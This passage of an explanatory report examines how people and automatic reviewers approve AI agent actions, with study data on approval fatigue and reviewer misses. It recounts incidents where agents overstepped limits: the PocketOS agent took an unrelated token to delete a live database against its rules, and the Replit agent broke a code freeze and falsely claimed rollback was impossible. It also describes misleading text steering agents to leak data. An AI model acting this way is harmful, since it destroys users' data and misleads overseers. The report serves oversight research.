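During a long job, customers cancel, prices change and the agent may have to revise its plan. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a fixed approval at the start therefore cannot be a complete solution. The remedy is to ask the user again when a change affects what they agreed to.

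*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a recorded run in which an airline customer with a basic economy ticket wants to swap a connecting flight for a nonstop one. The agent has to upgrade the cabin for $396 and then change the flight, which returns $510. The customer accepts the initial charge after learning that the two steps produce a net refund, but asks to confirm each one separately. After the upgrade, the software no longer relies on the first confirmation. It checks the flight change against the new booking and asks for another confirmation, showing the exact flight and the refund. The customer therefore sees the whole plan at the start and still decides on the second step with current information.

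*Trident* (2026) applies a stricter rule. When a tool call falls outside the policy for the task but within the user's fixed outer limits, the user can approve that exact call once. If the agent proposes the same call again, the call needs new approval. To give wider permission, such as allowing payments to a named vendor during the task, the user has to request an amendment. A language model drafts it, a checker compares it with the outer limits, and the software adopts it only after the user confirms the text.

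Under such a rule, 200 card charges could require 200 approvals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* is more permissive and would let several tool calls carry out one decision without new approval, as long as they stay within that decision's scope. An owner can combine the two approaches by approving an exact list of 200 charges and having the software allow only charges that match it. If three customers cancel overnight, the agent should show the owner only those three changes. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked to see what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

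### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Misleading text in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, but the report contains data the user did not want to share.

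Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. Up-front approval would miss it because sending a report to the auditor was always part of the plan. Step-by-step approval can miss it too, since the last prompt shows only the last step.

The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action about to run, and a sentence describing what that action and the earlier steps do together. The reviewer can open the events that sentence is based on. The software builds this account from its own record of tool calls and of which files came from which data, without relying on the agent's description.

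In a study from November 2026, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests violated the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
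| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing people more facts. Arranging those facts in the ledger lowered the rate by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have had no effect.

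The ledger also didn't help in the cases most relevant to long chains. When a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the ordinary log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a result that passes through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

The unsafe approvals imply that reviewers caught 45% of violations with the short description and 76% with the ledger. At the higher rate, a check before step 8 of the original billing plan would save about 185 minutes instead of 110, ignoring any good work the owner wrongly rejects. The ledger might help the firm less, however, because reviewers who rarely see a violation may become less attentive than the study's volunteers, who saw one in every second request. The volunteers could also compare each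 request with a written restriction, which the owner lacks unless the instructions say that no customer may pay twice for the same period.

Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind the ledger separately on scripted cases, and it flagged 107 of 120 violations. When they let it block actions by one of their two agents, the number of runs with a harmful result fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. The software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a complete record of earlier steps, but only 16 without that record.

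### Faster review and false confidence

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of their new display, participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one.

Even this small difference seems to have come from the correct answers. Going by the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With only twelve participants, these differences are uncertain.

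The new display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence. The ledger avoids this problem because it doesn't use the agent's account, but its software can also make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would notice a wrong ledger entry, and they say this needs to be studied next.

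Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me*. The 36 participants were about equally confident in every task, but the share of defects they found varied considerably. An owner who feels sure about a plan after reading it should still keep the later checkpoints.

### Consent that stretches

Broad consent can cover actions that the user never considered. Wang, Li and Tian observe that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that nothing in current products systematically narrows it again. Users of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined can change permissions by hand later, but they have to remember which ones are still in force. An approval that expires at the end of the job avoids this problem.

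Approving a plan can also change how often the agent asks for permission afterwards. In Claude Code, one approval option switches the session to auto mode, in which a separate model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Where auto mode is unavailable, the corresponding option accepts file edits without asking. A user who picks this option because the plan looks good is also deciding how the later steps will be reviewed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that approving a plan is not permission to use any method, and that auto mode is not a guarantee.

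An older comparison is Android, which up to version 5.1 listed an app's permissions at installation and required the user to accept all of them or do without the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the people surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions allowed. The permission screens did help a minority, as a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of them.

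In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week and later showed them when their apps had requested access to protected data. The participants had approved this access before they knew when the apps would use it. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and overall they considered more than a third of the requests invasive. In one logged case, Spotify scanned for wireless networks while the phone's user was playing Solitaire.

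*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) then compared different times to ask for permission. Over an average of 32 days, 131 people answered occasional prompts on their phones about whether they would allow a request that an app had just made. Approval at installation would have matched their answers 25% of the time. Asking the first time an app wanted a type of data would have matched 84%. A model that used the situation and the person's earlier decisions, and prompted the person when its confidence was low, matched about 95%.

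Asking at first use works less well when the situation changes. For example, a user may share their location to get directions, and the app may later use it for advertising. But asking every time is impractical. According to the group's earlier field data, asking the user about even one decision in ten would have meant a prompt every three minutes.

For agents, this suggests asking for permission when an action first comes up in a new context, instead of collecting every permission at the start. The comparison is limited because a phone permission can remain in force for years, while the billing plan covers a single job and names its steps. The phone studies also measured whether a decision matched people's wishes, not whether people noticed mistakes.

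### Rules set in advance

People can also give up-front approval through rules about types of action, such as "never delete anything". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared such rules with two other methods. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

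Some participants approved every action. For others, a model allowed eight actions and passed the remaining ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The rest set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review first | Rules set in advance |
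|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

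The rules mostly didn't settle decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and so had to decide during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "allow" and "never" rules blocked 31 of 46 unrequested actions, while participants blocked 66 of the 199 that "ask" rules referred to them.

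The study doesn't show why people with rules approved more of what they saw. They were asked only about the types of action they had set to "ask", so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others. For private data, choosing "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any necessary ones, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They did not know what the assistant would try to do, and people approving a plan at the start have the same difficulty.

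The results probably don't measure harm well. Nothing real was at stake, and one of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved. After the initial random assignment, Yan also recruited some people for only the group with rules, although the result was similar without them.

Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. "Ask before spending money" leaves the billing owner's decision for later, whereas "never charge a customer twice for the same period" settles it in advance. The second rule would also have stopped the faulty charges, if the software could check which period each customer had paid for.

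### A general instruction and a final basket

Some payment systems for agents now separate a general instruction from approval of the final purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digital records signed cryptographically so that any later change can be detected. In the version the AP2 overview describes, an intent mandate sets the conditions under which an agent may buy something, and a cart mandate records the user's final approval of the exact items. PayPal says the merchant signs the cart first, to guarantee that it will fulfil the order, and the user then signs to approve it.

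The user therefore gives a broad approval before the agent starts shopping and a specific one when the items are known. The billing owner could do the same. The owner would first instruct the agent to bill June, charge no more than 12,000 euros in total and charge nobody twice for the same period. Before step 9, the owner would approve the final list of names and amounts.

The cart approval is meant for purchases where the user is present. When the user is absent, the agent can buy with only the intent mandate, so the user's protection depends on the conditions in that mandate. For example, "buy running shoes" leaves far more to the agent than "buy these shoes in size 42 for at most 90 euros before Friday".

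The current AP2 specification has a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a linked payment mandate for paying for it. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog describes both as open while the agent is assembling the cart and closed once the cart is final. It also reports that the FIDO Alliance, the standards body behind passkeys, took over AP2's development in May 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the card standards body EMVCo is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to look up what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

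These records show what the user approved, so they can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they don't show whether the user had a realistic chance of spotting a mistake. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users may become "liability sponges" if companies rely on them for safety without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent. A billing owner who signs a list of 200 charges without seeing which period each one covers takes on responsibility for the double charges but has little chance of preventing them.

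## Records of how people approve agent actions in everyday use

The earlier calculations assumed that an owner catches half of all errors at a checkpoint, but that figure was a placeholder. Since early 2026, several companies that make coding agents have published records of what their users approve and refuse. These users were doing their own work, so the records are more realistic than most experiments. But they don't directly show what share of errors users catch, because nobody knows how many approved actions were mistakes.

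### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the approval rate for single actions at 93%. The two approval rates may cover different users and kinds of request, so they don't establish that approval is rising.

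In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report a similar pattern in one week of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked a person to approve 15.8% of its tool calls, and people approved 97.1% of those requests. Overall, they refused about one tool call in 220.

A reviewer's rejection rate does not show how many dangerous requests they catch. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those ten approves 99% of requests. A reviewer who refuses 30 harmless requests and allows all ten dangerous ones approves 97%, and so looks stricter despite catching no dangerous ones. Most single requests are probably harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

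People can also reject a plan without mistakes because it does more than they wanted or they prefer another approach. The 39% suggests that users read plans closely enough to form an opinion, but not that they find the errors. In He and colleagues' experiment, most participants trusted the flawed plans.

Approval rates leave out actions that run without a permission prompt, and many users turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off, and the equivalent figure for Kiro is 13.4%. Of Claude Code users, 62% have at some point worked with prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

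*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. But people seldom report sessions that went well, so these counts don't show how risky automatic approval is.

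### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August post also reports a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

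The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The model that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed the same.

These rates greatly reduce the value of the check before the billing agent deletes the old database. With the same invented losses, the check saves 0.096 × 0.17 × 3,000, or about 49 minutes, at a detection rate of 17%, instead of 143. At 5%, it saves about 14 minutes, only about four more than the ten it takes.

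However, the testers were answering prompts in the middle of other work. An owner who spends ten minutes comparing the mapping with last year's bills is doing a different task and may catch much more. A ten-second glance at the prompt would be worth the time even at a 5% catch rate. The result is therefore a reason not to set aside time for a check and then merely click through it.

The study has other limits. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a project's owner. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more careless people as well as more tired ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the model blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also published the results while making the automatic reviewer its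 default.

In the study, adding a person to the model would also have stopped few extra commands. People blocked only six (5%) of the 116 commands the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people and the model had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that the commands a model misses are also harder for people to recognise. A second reviewer who looks at the same prompt may therefore add less than the formula predicts.

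People did much better in studies where dangerous or unwanted requests were common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure.

| Study | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of these that people refused |
|---|---|---|
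| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | About 34% | 66% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |

The people and the requests differed between studies, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Wauters's players also knew they were being tested on spotting threats. Even so, 7% approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Detection rates from such studies may be a poor guide to how well a checkpoint works where mistakes are rare.

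### Approval and experience

The best field evidence on approval fatigue comes from people who review agents' finished code. On GitHub, where programmers share code, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that somebody usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025, 11,429 reviews in total.

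| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rates are lower for pull requests than for permission prompts, partly because a reviewer can comment on a pull request without approving or refusing it. During the first half of 2025, approval of agents' code rose while approval of code written by people in the same repositories fell. The typical size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed, so the rise was not simply due to shorter pull requests.

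Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than a reasoned increase in trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. All the main agents received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the reviewers were right to approve more. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of a longer queue rather than closer reading.

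An owner who approves more and more of an agent's work can't tell from the approvals alone whether the agent has improved or the reviews have got worse. A test like the one Anthropic ran, with known mistakes planted early and late in a person's reviewing history, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### How practitioners say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

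One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, planned to read nothing and just test the result. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a preference. A program that learns from a tired user's approvals would learn to approve the kinds of requests that user had stopped reading.

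Practitioners are more cautious about some requests than others. For requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 76.6% said they looked more closely, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to allow an action that only reads data. For deletion, 69.2% were less likely to give permission, and 23.4% said they never would.

These answers roughly match where the formulas place a human checkpoint, but the prompts don't always give users the information they need. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, and that irreversible actions require extra confirmation. The billing agent's deletion prompt could include "no other copy exists" or "restorable for 30 days", which would help the owner more than the name of the command.

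A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people either refuse a single action or rule out a whole approach. If the billing owner refuses to let the agent delete the old database, the agent shouldn't be allowed to empty its tables either.

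All of this is self-reported, and people's impressions can be misleading. In Yan's experiment, participants felt about equally in control under all three permission systems, even though those who set rules in advance blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions.

### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one human message and the next.

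Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting, since manual approval was the default at the time.

Interruption works well for reversible steps. If the billing owner sees the agent converting records wrongly and stops it, only a few minutes of work are lost. But the agent could send 200 emails before the owner has read the first line. Interruption also requires somebody to be watching, whereas an agent at a checkpoint waits even if its owner is out. Experienced users' habits are therefore a poor guide for steps that can't be undone.

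Such steps appear to be uncommon, at 0.8% of tool calls in the same study. Some human involvement appeared in 73% of calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people seem to supervise less when a job has more steps. These figures for human involvement are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked involvement where there was none.

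Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic did not establish whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

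These stops are consistent with how people and agents divide decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It used a model to list the decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

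Each user message led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent took about 12 actions per message when the user seemed to be an expert on the task, compared with five for novices, so the people best able to spot a mistake tend to let the agent do more before they check its work.

The billing agent's field mapping is an execution decision, so under this division of labour the agent would make it alone and then build on it for several more steps.

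### What automatic reviewers leave for people

Automatic reviewers take over most routine approvals, which changes where human checkpoints fall. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions with automatic review by default on every subscription plan from version 2.1.283. In October 2026, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on individual and team plans, so non-programmers now use it too.

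In the version that Anthropic described in March, actions passed through three levels:

1. Tools that only read or search ran without review, as did actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits inside the project folder also ran without review, because the user could examine and reverse them later.
3. Everything else went to the automatic reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

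The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that favours blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again in a second stage with more reasoning, which removes most false alarms. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer method. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the user has to judge the action after the agent has tried several alternatives.

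OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar arrangement around a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, all of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven actions. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of them and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

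The code editor Cursor also has an automatic reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes it as lenient when little is at stake and more cautious when a mistake would matter. The table compares it with the systems from OpenAI and Amazon.

| Product | Actions that the automatic reviewer checks | Share of these that it blocks | What reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
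| Codex | 7.2% | 1% | 3 of 10,000 actions |
| Kiro | About 30% | Under 1% | About 0.6% of all actions |
| Cursor | A small share | About 4% | At least one interruption in about 7% of chats |

The companies reported these figures themselves, and each company counts interruptions differently. The figures measure how much less often people have to answer approval requests, but not whether the right requests reach them.

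An automatic reviewer often judges an action mainly by whether the user wanted it, and may approve a consequential action if the user seems to have wanted it. OpenAI (2026) says that low-risk everyday actions should run without interruption and higher-risk ones should stop for review, but it lets its automatic reviewer approve a high-risk action when the user has authorised it clearly enough. If the billing owner approved a plan that includes deleting the old database, the agent might delete the database without asking again.

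Fixed rules can keep that checkpoint in place. In Kiro, a rule that marks an action as "always ask" takes effect before the automatic review, so the request goes straight to the user. Claude Code also applies the user's permission rules first, although it sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The billing owner could leave the conversion of records to the automatic reviewer and require personal approval for charging cards, sending emails and deleting data.

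This gives the owner a middle option that many users of commercial agents have lacked. Michael and Roesner examined five such agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

### What automatic reviewers miss

Anthropic also tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Employees had refused some of these actions, and others were found afterwards. The reviewer allowed about nine of the 52 (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

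In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using 128 operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests left out some of the user's intended limits. In one, the agent was asked to remove old experiment files but not told to delete only the user's own files, and it proposed deleting a colleague's.

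The researchers first recorded what each product's reviewer did with the original requests. They then resubmitted the same actions with a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved at first | After stating the limits | Permitted actions blocked at first | After stating the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
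| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the forbidden actions at first and 67% when the researchers repeated the original requests as a baseline, so its judgements varied from run to run. That product's sample was also small, with 24 forbidden actions. But the improvement after stating the limits was large for all three products.

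Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. No reviewer could have known these rules, and a stronger model didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues took each added sentence from the benchmark's answer key, so it was better than most users would write. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with these sentences, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. An owner who writes a precise sentence at the start can therefore prevent some bad actions and make later automatic checks more reliable.

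The tester study's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the rate can be much lower for an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target. The mapping error makes the billing plan's deletion harmful, but the command looks exactly like the one the owner requested, so it would be a mistake to put 89% into the formula for that deletion and expect a saving of 255 minutes.

Claude Code's reviewer also receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out what the tools return, partly to keep out misleading text, so the reviewer would not see the billing period in the old database. Cursor's reviewer can open files before deciding, but it would still have to suspect that the mapping was wrong. An automatic reviewer can therefore stop an unauthorised deletion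 but not be much use against a latent error.

Records of real use are more favourable to automatic review. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and the sample contained only flagged sessions from accounts that shared their data, so the difference could partly reflect who uses each mode and which sessions the system flags.

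Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (those in live use) themselves. In March, it wrote that automatic review was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it might be a step backwards for people who already check every action carefully. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in one test, but most of them were probably not reviewing carefully, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict this advice. Some accidents have also happened after a person approved the action.

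The case for a few personal checkpoints depends on people looking more closely when they are asked less often. Yan's results don't support this so far, because participants blocked no more of the unrequested actions when a model had screened out some of the harmless requests. But participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes on average, too short a time for much fatigue to develop. A better test would plant an error in a month of ordinary work and compare people who receive three approval requests a week with people who receive 50 a day.

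## Accidents and tests in which agents did not stop

An agent that always recognised when to ask would need no fixed checkpoints. Accidents and tests suggest that agents recognise this too unreliably to be trusted with irreversible steps. In the two accidents with the fullest accounts, the agent did something its written instructions prohibited.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

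1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for every operation in the account.
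4. It sent one delete request. Railway's software carried this out without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared along with the volume.

The volume held live customer data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one is consistent with what happened.

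Nothing had changed by the end of step 3, so the last chance to stop the agent without harm was just before the request. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but no software enforced this. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to interrupt it.

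Euronews (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, eventually recovered everything, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The deletion was still irreversible in practice for PocketOS, because only Railway could undo it, and for more than a day Railway could not say whether it would succeed.

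Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but a request sent directly to its programming interface (API) took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion through the API had no grace period. After the PocketOS accident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to the API (Railway, 2026) and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane complained that customers couldn't limit what a token was allowed to do. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

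Up-front approval would not have caught the deletion, because the plan was a routine job in staging. A prompt just before the request would have come at the right moment, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so the reviewer would have had to work out that it held live data. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message.

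The agent could also have asked when it found the mismatched credential. Crane could probably have answered in a minute, but it is hard to write a fixed rule for an obstacle nobody expected.

### A code freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had reacted to database queries that returned no results, and that it had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

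SaaStr, Lemkin's firm, says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. It also found, unexpectedly, that development work and the live application shared one database.

The agent's last harmless step was reading the empty results. It then ran delete commands, which one would expect to be irreversible, and told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the right internal documents.

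An agent can therefore be wrong about which steps are reversible. It has less reason to ask before a deletion it wrongly believes can be undone, and its owner may give up on data that is still there if the agent wrongly believes the deletion is permanent. The billing owner should run a test or ask the database provider to find out whether data can be restored, rather than rely on the agent.

A software-enforced stop before any change to the live database would have caught this deletion. Replit instead announced changes that make such a stop less necessary: automatic separation of development and live data, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so development changes don't directly affect live data.

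### An inbox, a project folder and a television season

ICAEW reports that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher who works on AI security and safety. When such a deletion becomes irreversible depends on the mail program. Selecting messages changes nothing, and messages moved to the bin can be restored until the program empties it, but permanent deletion can't be undone.

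When an agent clears an inbox, the best place for a checkpoint is after it has listed the messages it wants to delete and before it deletes any. An agent that decides message by message never produces such a list. A fixed limit, such as 20 deletions without approval, would at least cap the loss, even if the agent ignored an instruction to ask for approval.

Similar accidents have happened with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. The agent at PocketOS made much the same mistake.

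In a September case, a reasonable request gave no sign of the damage that would follow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's account of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files from a live project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions (links to folders elsewhere). It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery.

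If the agent had asked for permission to clear the test environment, the developer would probably have agreed. A request that gave the number and location of the files would have been more useful. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since been deleted.

The facts of an October case are in dispute. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had erased the finished season of a reality show weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human error, denied that an agent had acted independently and said the big problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again. Whoever deleted the files, the production company had treated the deletion as reversible when it wasn't. An owner should test a backup by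 restoring something from it before relying on it to skip a checkpoint.

### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

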